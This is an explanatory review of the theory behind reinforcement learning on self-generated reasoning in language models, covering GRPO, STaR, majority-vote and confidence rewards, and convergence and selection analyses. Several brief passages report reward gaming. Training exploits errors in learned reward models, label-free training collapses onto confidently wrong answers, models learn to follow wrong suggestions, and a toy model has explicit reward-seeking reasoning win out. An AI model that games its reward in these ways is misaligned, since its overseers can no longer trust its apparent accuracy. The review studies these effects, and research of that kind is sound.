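# Why reinforcement learning on self-generated reasoning improves language models: what theory explains and what it does not

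## How language models are trained on their own reasoning

Reinforcement learning on self-generated reasoning trains large language models to solve problems in mathematics, programming and science. The model writes several attempts at a question, an automatic rule scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody writes out the reasoning for the model to copy. When a program can check the final answer, researchers usually call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) credit RLVR with the strong results of models such as DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 series. Performance also improves, at least for a while, when there is no answer key and the reward comes from the model's own outputs. It is an open question why either version works.

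A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it and repeating the step produces a whole response. The probability of a response $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

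Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. A language model is a policy if we treat the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action. The base model is the policy before reinforcement learning begins, whatever other training it has had.

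A language model usually responds to a hard question with intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, followed by a final answer. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of calculating how much a family spends when it orders a 10-dollar appetizer and four main courses at 20 dollars each, then tips 20%. One sampled chain of thought adds 10 and 80, multiplies by 1.2 and arrives at 108 dollars. Another leaves out the appetizer and arrives at 96 dollars.

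### One round of training

Each round begins with a question from the training set. The model answers it several times, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the responses differ. A rule gives each response a number, the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly, and the next round samples from the changed model.

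The quantity to increase is the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]$. The obstacle is that the reward comes from a check on finished text, and there is no way to differentiate such a check with respect to $\theta$. The classic way round it is REINFORCE, a family of rules from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average over samples:

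$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the response $y$ more likely. For each sampled response, the algorithm takes a small step along it:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

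Here $\eta$ sets the step size, and the baseline $b$ is a typical reward for this prompt. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average direction unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. A good baseline also makes the individual steps less noisy. The difference $r-b$ is called the advantage, and the step makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

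Methods of this kind go by the name of policy gradients, and they differ largely in where the baseline comes from. An older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper option, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the others:

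$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers the restaurant question eight times and three responses reach 108. The rewards are three ones and five zeros, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.375\times0.625}\approx0.484$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $0.625/0.484\approx1.29$, and each wrong one gets $-0.375/0.484\approx-0.77$. If only one response had been right, it would have gotten an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38, so a correct response gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rarer. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question has no effect on the update.

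GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a response. If a response contains a mistake but still reaches the correct answer, 108, training therefore reinforces the mistake as much as the sound steps around it.

The full GRPO objective adds two brakes. Write $\rho_i=\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)$ for the factor by which a response's probability has changed since the model sampled it. In the form that DeepSeek later used for its reasoning models, the algorithm maximizes the average over questions of

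$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

The clipping removes any further gain from a response once its probability has moved more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the intended direction. The last term keeps the policy near a reference model by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At the first step after sampling, $\rho_i=1$, so apart from the penalty the update is REINFORCE with advantage $A_i$.

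### Training with an answer key but no marked steps

The phrase "without labels" has two meanings. It can mean that nobody has marked the reasoning steps, although the final answers are known (answer-supervised training). It can also mean that the final answers are unknown too, so the reward comes only from the model's own outputs or probabilities (label-free training). The popular term "self-improvement" covers both. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, apply it to any loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even one that includes a teacher model or a verifier.

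Training a model on chains of thought selected by whether their final answers are correct goes back to the "Self-Taught Reasoner" (*STaR*) of Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They prompted a model with about ten worked examples and had it write a chain of thought and an answer for each question in a dataset. In each round, they fine-tuned the original model on the responses with correct answers, then used the improved model to generate responses for the next round. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and deleted the hint before training.

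The filter's reward is $r=1$ if the sampled answer equals the known one and $r=0$ otherwise. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that fine-tuning on the responses that pass the filter approximates a policy gradient with this reward. There is no baseline, so wrong responses contribute nothing to the update, whereas GRPO would make them less likely. In the group of eight, STaR's filter would give correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, while GRPO gives them 1.29 and −0.77. Sampling again from the improved model also matters. *DeepSeekMath* compared this kind of filtering on samples from the current model and on samples from the starting model. The two performed similarly early in training, but samples from the current model gave clearly better results later.

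The test model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, its accuracy rose from 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt to 72.5% after STaR. Fine-tuning the same model to answer directly, with no reasoning, reached 60.0%, so the answer labels alone do not explain the whole gain. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy was 3.1% with worked examples, 10.7% after STaR and 5.8% after fine-tuning to answer directly. STaR failed with the smaller GPT-2, even on arithmetic, because the first cycle needs a model that already does better than chance. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess is right one time in five, and some bad reasoning passes the filter.

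The turning point came in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no prior fine-tuning on worked solutions. The reward was a plain sum:

$$r=r_{\text{accuracy}}+r_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy part of the reward compares the final answer with the known one for mathematics, and runs the code against test cases for programming. The format part checks only that the reasoning is between the designated markers, not its content. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

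R1-Zero's share of correct single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Its responses also grew much longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach, though it was not directly rewarded for either. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because it had found that large-scale training exploits their errors. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 is a separate model whose training included curated examples of reasoning and further rounds of fine-tuning, so R1-Zero is clearer evidence of what answer checking alone can do.

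### Training with no answer key

Zelikman and colleagues had suggested that a majority vote among sampled responses might replace the known answer. Later in 2022, Huang and colleagues tried this on a 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. They sampled 32 chains of thought per question, kept those that reached the most common answer and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Both figures were measured using a majority vote at test time.

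In 2025, several groups replaced the answer check in GRPO with such signals. He et al. sort the resulting rewards into two families. Ensemble-based rewards measure agreement among several responses, and certainty-based rewards measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, belongs to the first family. If $a_1,\dots,a_N$ are the final answers of $N$ sampled responses, the reward of response $i$ is

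$$r_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a]\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the restaurant example, suppose the five wrong responses all give different answers. Then 108 wins with three votes, and the advantages are the same as in answer-supervised training. If four of the five wrong responses give 96, that answer wins, so those four get an advantage of +1 and the three correct responses get −1.

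In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. The model trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers, so the figure measures accuracy on problems it had practised. Training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on others. The gains were uneven, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

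Intuitor drops the vote and scores each response by the model's certainty while writing it. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a quantity called self-certainty. With $U$ for the uniform distribution over the vocabulary $V$ and $p_t$ for the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, it is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

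The reward is zero if the model spreads its probability evenly over all tokens, and it grows as the probability concentrates on a few. The formula does not use the final answer. Training with Intuitor on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset raised Qwen2.5-3B from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, a separate set of 500 competition problems. GRPO reached 63.6%, both with the real answers and with a vote. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test far from the training material, Intuitor raised the model from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO with the real answers left it at 8.5%. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH500, but this larger gain needs more caution. The base model tended to produce repetitive text, so part of the gain is the recovery of coherent output.

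RENT, short for reinforcement learning via entropy minimization, is a close relative. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the reward that Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, chose is the negative of its average over the response:

$$r(x,y)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

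Up to a constant, negative entropy is the KL divergence from $p_t$ to $U$, the reverse of the direction used in self-certainty. Both rewards are higher for more concentrated distributions, but they differ when one token has nearly all the probability. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. If one token has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, self-certainty is 2.08 and entropy is 0.17. Changing these probabilities to 0.9997 and 0.0001 raises self-certainty to 5.52, but entropy can fall by at most 0.17 because it cannot go below zero.

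With RENT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024, again after practice on the test questions. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested how much of this gain came from learning to format answers correctly. A reward for correct format alone raised the score to 15.6%, as did a coin-flip reward, so formatting does not explain most of the gain on this model. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the format reward did slightly better than RENT on the same test, 8.6% against 8.2%. He and colleagues found that accuracy first rises and later falls during training, so all these label-free results also depend on when training stops.

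### Stronger teachers and machine checkers

Two other kinds of training look similar, but their gains are simpler to explain. One is fine-tuning on the outputs of a stronger model, often called distillation. The smaller model learns to reproduce complete solutions, including the steps, so its gains can come from the stronger model. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-R1 to produce several small reasoning models this way, so their improvement is not evidence that a model can learn from its own reasoning.

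The other is self-play in which a program checks the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both invents programming tasks and solves them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver must infer one of the three from the other two. A Python interpreter runs the program to establish the right output and to check the solver's answer. Trained this way without human-written questions or answers, a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.9 points across mathematics benchmarks. "Zero data" in the paper's subtitle means zero human data, because the interpreter supplies a correct label for every task.

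A proof checker can do the same job. AlphaProof learned to write proofs in the formal language Lean, where software verifies every step. It was part of the system with which Google DeepMind (2024) earned 28 of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. Self-play counts as label-free only if the model also acts as the judge. In R-Zero, for instance, one model sets problems for another, and a majority vote among the solver's own responses determines which answers to reward.

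### The missing theory

Researchers developed these methods before they could explain why they work. In *RL-STaR*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote of STaR and its answer-supervised successors that "a theoretical foundation explaining these improvements is lacking". They noted that most theories of chain of thought assumed training data with the reasoning steps already written out, and that theories of reinforcement learning did not address how language models improve at multi-step reasoning.

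In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), Huang, Block and colleagues wrote of label-free training that "a fundamental understanding of self-improvement remains missing", and they then offered a partial theory. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* said that there was still no formal account of when self-generated labels are reliable, and that this made label-free methods harder to design.

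## What a theory would have to explain, and what policy-gradient theory already covers

An explanation of why this training works has to answer six questions.

1. Where does the learning signal come from? An answer key supplies outside information with every reward. In label-free training the model receives nothing from outside except the questions, so a theory has to identify what its votes or probabilities contain that a single response lacks.
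2. Why does the average update favor correct answers? A single update can reinforce a lucky guess or a popular mistake. Training helps only if the pushes toward correct answers outweigh these errors.
3. Why do unrewarded steps improve? The reward depends on the final answer, and faulty reasoning sometimes ends in the right one. Yet R1-Zero came to check its work more often with no direct reward for checking.
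4. Why does training on some problems help on others? Intuitor trained a model on mathematics and its programming score rose, while TTRL's training on competition problems slightly lowered a science score. A theory has to account for both the transfer and its failures.
5. Which base models improve, and how far? STaR worked with GPT-J but failed with GPT-2, and RENT beat a mere format reward on a Qwen model but not on a Llama model. A theory should predict such differences from measurements of the base model, along with the level at which the gains run out.
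6. When does improvement stop or reverse? In label-free training, accuracy can fall while the self-assigned reward keeps rising, which is the stage called collapse. A theory of the rise should also locate the turning point.

Policy-gradient theory is older than large language models, and it settles a part of this.

### Convergence to the highest expected reward

The REINFORCE formula treats a whole response as one action. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues published in 2000, covers sequences of actions. For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. If responses are finite and the reward comes at the end, the theorem is

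$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a}Q(s_t,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $Q(s_t,a)$ is the expected reward if the model writes token $a$ next and then continues as usual. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, $Q$ is the chance that the final answer will be right. The theorem requires a differentiable policy and a reward rule that does not change with $\theta$. On average, training pushes the model toward tokens that raise its chance of success, even if they come long before the answer. But $Q$ depends on what the current model would write afterward, so a token can have a high value because it leads this model to a lucky guess.

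The theorem gives the direction of one step. It is harder to determine where many steps lead, because expected reward is not a concave function of the parameters and gradient ascent might settle on a poor policy. The cleanest results are for tabular softmax policies. In such a policy, each action in each state has an adjustable number of its own, a logit $\theta(a)$, and the probabilities are

$$\pi_\theta(a)=\frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}$$

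Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, begin with a single state, which corresponds to one question with $K$ possible responses. The gradient on each logit is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(a)}=\pi_\theta(a)\Big(r(a)-\sum_b\pi_\theta(b)\,r(b)\Big)$$

A response's logit rises if its reward is above average, at a rate proportional to the response's current probability. Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2019 that repeating this update converges to the best policy. Their proof extends to problems with many states, provided the step size is small. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives the maximum step size as $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future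 time steps that matter.

Mei and colleagues added the speed. With a step size of 2/5, the gap to the best possible reward after $t$ steps is at most

$$\max_a r(a)-J(\theta_t)\le\frac{1}{c^2\,t}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in training. They also proved that no rate better than $1/t$ is possible for this update. The bound assumes exact gradients instead of samples, fixed rewards between 0 and 1, and a separate logit for every response.

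The constant $c$ can be very small. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward is 0.149, so the gradients on the first two logits are 0.0085 and 0.0376. The second-best response's logit initially rises more than four times as fast as the best one's, and the policy favors the second-best response for a long time before shifting to the best. This can't happen when rewards are only 0 or 1, but progress still depends on the starting probability of a correct response.

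If all $K$ responses start equally likely, the bound becomes $5K^2/t$. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens, so the bound would fall below 1, the largest possible gap, only after $5\times10^{1000}$ steps. R1-Zero's whole run lasted 10,400 steps. Training is feasible because pretraining has given some correct responses a usable probability. That probability is the central quantity in bounds based on coverage, but classical convergence theory takes it as given.

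Long sequences of decisions can be worse still. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions per state on which the method needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to come within 0.07 of the best average value. Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. This holds even with exact gradients and a uniform starting policy. The problem is a chain in which each main state learns slowly until earlier ones have settled, and its learning time grows at least as the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if the first states took 1,000 steps, the third would take about 32,000 and the fifth about 5.6 million. The construction is a worst case, and natural policy gradient, a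 relative of PPO that rescales each step, avoids the blow-up. Still, it rules out the argument that training must be fast merely because it converges.

Even if a run reached the maximum expected reward, the model's reasoning would not necessarily improve. With an answer key, reaching the maximum means that the model answers every training question correctly. Any mixture of correct responses achieves this, including one made up entirely of bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. Reaching the maximum also doesn't imply that the model would do better on new questions. In a tabular policy, each prompt has its own logits, so training on one question doesn't change the responses to any other. A neural network shares its parameters across questions, and transfer must come from this sharing, which the tabular assumption removes.

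The convergence results also don't distinguish good base models from bad ones. A softmax policy gives every response some probability, so in the limit GPT-2 would succeed as surely as GPT-J. In label-free training, a high reward doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time earns the full majority-vote reward. The majority answer also changes as the model changes, which violates the assumption of a fixed reward. Classical theory explains why the average update favors correct answers when an answer key defines the reward, and it shows that convergence speed depends on the starting point. To explain more, work such as *RL-STaR* adds assumptions about the reasoning steps.

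### What the common algorithms maximize

Expected reward is not quite what most of these algorithms increase. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, studied updates that sample several responses, give each a weight and adjust the model in proportion to the weights. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the total probability of all correct responses to question $x$. They proved that, for rewards of 0 and 1, a broad class of such updates follows on average the gradient of

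$$J_h(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(p_\theta(x))\big]$$

where $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. The class includes every rule in which a response's weight depends only on whether it is correct and on how many of the others are.

The chain rule, $\nabla h(p)=h'(p)\,\nabla p$, gives the function $h$ for each method. Plain REINFORCE estimates $\nabla p$, so $h(p)=p$. Rejection sampling draws responses until it has enough correct ones and averages the update over those alone. This divides the REINFORCE gradient by $p$, and since $1/p$ is the derivative of $\log p$, the objective is $\log p$. GRPO divides the gradient by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for a 0/1 reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Its objective is therefore $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, whose derivative is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The last two objectives are approximate when groups are finite, and the result leaves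 out GRPO's clipping and KL penalty.

The simplest case shows the difference. Let the model choose between one right and one wrong response with a single logit $z$, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $dp/dz=p(1-p)$. The push on the logit is then $h'(p)\,p(1-p)$:

| Algorithm | $h(p)$ | Push on the logit | At $p=0.01$ | At $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| GRPO | $\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $\tfrac12\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.050 | 0.25 |
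| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 0.99 | 0.50 |

GRPO's scaling includes the extra factor of 2, which raises its pushes to 0.10 and 0.50, just as doubling the step size would. The relative push on hard and easy questions is more informative. REINFORCE pushes 25 times harder on a question the model gets right half the time than on one it gets right 1% of the time. GRPO pushes 5 times harder on the easier question, while rejection sampling pushes about twice as hard on the 1% question. If the logit follows its gradient in small steps at a common step size, raising $p$ from 1% to 50% takes about 19 times as long with $h(p)=p$ as with $\log p$, and about 7 times as long with $\arcsin\sqrt p$ as with $\log p$.

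These differences are smaller for finite groups of responses. At $p=0.01$, a group of 16, the size used for R1-Zero, contains no correct response 85% of the time. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives GRPO a push of about 0.037 instead of 0.10. If rejection sampling is limited to the same 16 responses, its push is about 0.15 instead of 0.99. If the model never produces a correct response, no choice of weights helps.

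If the model is flexible enough, all three objectives reach their maximum when it answers every question correctly with probability 1. The choice of $h$ still matters during training, because the questions share parameters and an update that helps one can hurt another. Davis and Recht saw no general reason to prefer any $h$ to $p$ itself, and compared the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification. Their result means that GRPO's normalization changes how much weight each question gets but adds no separate mechanism for favoring correct answers.

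### Maximum likelihood as the target

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a case for the logarithm. Ordinary supervised training maximizes the log-probability of the right answer. When a chain of thought comes before the answer, the corresponding quantity is $\log p$, with $p$ summed over all the chains that end in that answer. It has the expansion

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

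because $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ sampled responses all fail, and pass@$k$ is one minus that chance. Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, the gradient of pass@1. The later terms matter most when success is rare, since a model with a small $p$ may need many attempts to find a single correct response.

A fixed batch of $N$ samples is enough to estimate the first $N$ terms without bias. The algorithm averages the update over the correct responses, dividing by their number instead of by $N$. The average slope is then

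$$h'(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

At $p=0.01$, this is about 15 with 16 samples and almost exactly 100, the slope of the logarithm, with 1,000. Taking more samples therefore changes the objective, whereas in REINFORCE it only makes the estimate less noisy.

The practical version also subtracts the mean reward, and differs from GRPO's advantage only in dividing by the mean of the group's rewards instead of their standard deviation. If one response in eight is right, it gets an advantage of 7 and each wrong one gets −1, compared with 2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. If four are right, both methods give +1 and −1. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method did better than GRPO in every setting tested. On mathematics, it was up to 20 times as efficient when the trained model could make repeated attempts and a perfect checker picked out a correct one.

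Davis and Recht questioned the likelihood interpretation because a question can have several correct responses. This objection is much weaker for mathematics problems with one final answer, since different chains of thought can reach that same answer. It is more serious for programming, where many different programs are correct and the data do not single one out. In both cases, the argument for the logarithm concerns how to prioritize questions and does not explain how practice on one question improves the answer to another.

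### Training as selection

A different line of work follows behaviors instead of rewards. Let $s(x,y)$ measure some trait of a response, for example 1 if it checks its work and 0 if it does not, and let $T$ be the average of $s$ over the model's responses. Write $\omega=\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which an update changes a response's probability. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the change in $T$ is

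$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

with all averages taken under the old policy, where $\omega$ averages 1. This is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. A second term, $\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$, comes in if the trait score of a given response changes during training, as it can when the trait is a pattern of activity inside the network.

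The equation connects to rewards if each update multiplies a response's probability by about $1+\eta A$, where $A$ is its advantage. In that case

$$\Delta T\approx\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,s)$$

so a trait spreads if it tends to occur in responses with a high advantage. Take the group of eight responses to the restaurant question, three of them right. Suppose two of the right responses check their work, and so does one of the wrong ones. The covariance is $(2\times1.29-0.77)/8\approx0.23$, and checking becomes more common although the reward never refers to it. In the same way, sound reasoning spreads if it leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, which is the central assumption of a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025).

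Multiplying probabilities in this way gives the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, in which $\pi_i$ and $A_i$ are the probability and advantage of response $i$:

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt}=\eta\,\pi_i\Big(A_i-\sum_j\pi_jA_j\Big)$$

According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the replicator equation describes GRPO when a KL penalty regularizes each step. Without the penalty, the policy gradient has an extra factor that makes the probabilities of already common responses change faster. The replicator equation keeps the probability ratio of two equally good responses constant, but under the plain gradient each correct response's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, so the more common one pulls ahead. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) proves for GRPO's average dynamics that when two answers earn equal reward, the one that starts out more likely ends up with all the probability. Training can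 therefore reduce the variety of correct responses even when every response is graded correctly. Both analyses treat responses as separate items, as the classical convergence results do.

Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on two small language models. In the first test, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic with GRPO-style updates. Prompts could include another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate evaluation. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, the effect ended near zero. The summed covariances matched the measured change to within 0.033. In the second test, they tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base over 20 updates on grade-school word problems.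 Predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

This agreement mainly confirms that the sampling was accurate, because the equation is an identity and computing $\omega$ requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism and do not use it to forecast training. It is more informative that features positively correlated with reward before training generally became stronger and negatively correlated ones weaker, although most of the change happened within five updates. A covariance also does not establish a cause. As *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* points out, a trait and reproductive success may both result from something else. For example, long responses could become more common because careful responses happen to be long, even if length itself contributes nothing to reward.

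Forecasting requires a rule for how the covariances change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) breaks the change in a trait into separate training pressures and checks this breakdown on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result for one such strategy, reasoning explicitly about how to get reward. In the model, even if this strategy is rare at first, it outcompetes behaviors that earn reward without such reasoning when training is varied enough.

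The same argument could apply to useful habits such as checking a calculation. A habit that helps on a thousand problems is reinforced more often than a trick that helps on only one. But this assumes that reinforcing the habit on one problem makes it more common on the others. The selection equations take the size of this effect as an input, and it depends on how the network represents the problems.

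## Why rewarding only final answers can improve the steps before them

Rewarding only final answers can make good steps more common, because responses that contain them reach the correct answer more often. Whether this also removes bad reasoning depends on whether the model learns from a successful response only a whole solution to one question, or steps it can reuse on other questions.

### STaR step by step

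STaR alternates between keeping the responses with correct final answers and fine-tuning on them. The model writes each response by choosing the most probable next token at each step. Fine-tuning restarts from the original model in every round to avoid overfitting, so each round builds on earlier ones only through the training data.

This loop stalls when the model stops solving new questions, because a question without a correct response adds no data. Zelikman and colleagues avoided this with the hints they gave after failures. On addition problems, one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model learned sums of each length only after it had mastered sums one digit shorter. After 16 rounds with sums of one to five digits, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to give the answer directly.

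There is some evidence that the reasoning also improved. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 CommonsenseQA questions that the model answered correctly both before and after STaR, and asked 20 people to rank the explanations for ten questions each. The raters were 30% more likely to rank the STaR explanation above the earlier one. They also preferred the STaR explanations to ones written by people, though this may partly be because the human explanations were poor.

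When responses were sampled with more randomness to get more data, more of them reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the written working for addition problems became nonsense. The filter was the same as with less random sampling, so a theory has to explain when filtering on answers improves the steps and when it doesn't.

### The chain of thought as a hidden variable

One approach treats the chain of thought as a latent variable, a quantity that affects the outcome but is missing from the data. The dataset contains a question $x$ and its known answer $a^*$, while the reasoning $z$ between them is hidden. The probability of a correct answer is a sum over all possible chains:

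$$p_\theta(x)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$$

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, set out to maximize $\log p_\theta(x)$. If the chain settles the answer, for instance by ending in "the answer is 108", the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(z\mid x,a^*)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta(z\mid x,a^*)=\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

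The distribution on the right is the posterior, which reweights the chains the model already writes by how likely each one is to produce the right answer. A simple way to sample from it is to generate chains and discard those that reach a wrong answer, as STaR's filter does. STaR therefore resembles expectation maximization, a standard method for incomplete data that alternates between filling in the hidden variable and refitting the model.

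Phan and colleagues describe STaR as a biased version of this method that gives too little weight to hard questions when the hints fail. Their algorithm, TRICE, stores one chain for each question and replaces it whenever a new attempt succeeds. A hard question therefore still contributes its last successful chain in rounds when the model fails. TRICE outperformed both STaR and fine-tuning on human-written reasoning on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

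Policy gradients aim at the same posterior. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, showed that for a 0/1 reward, the part of the gradient that acts on the chain of thought is

$$-\,p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(z\mid x,a^*)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is a copy of the current model that stays fixed during the update. The model moves toward its own successful chains. GRPO has the same target and changes only the factor in front, from $p$ to $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

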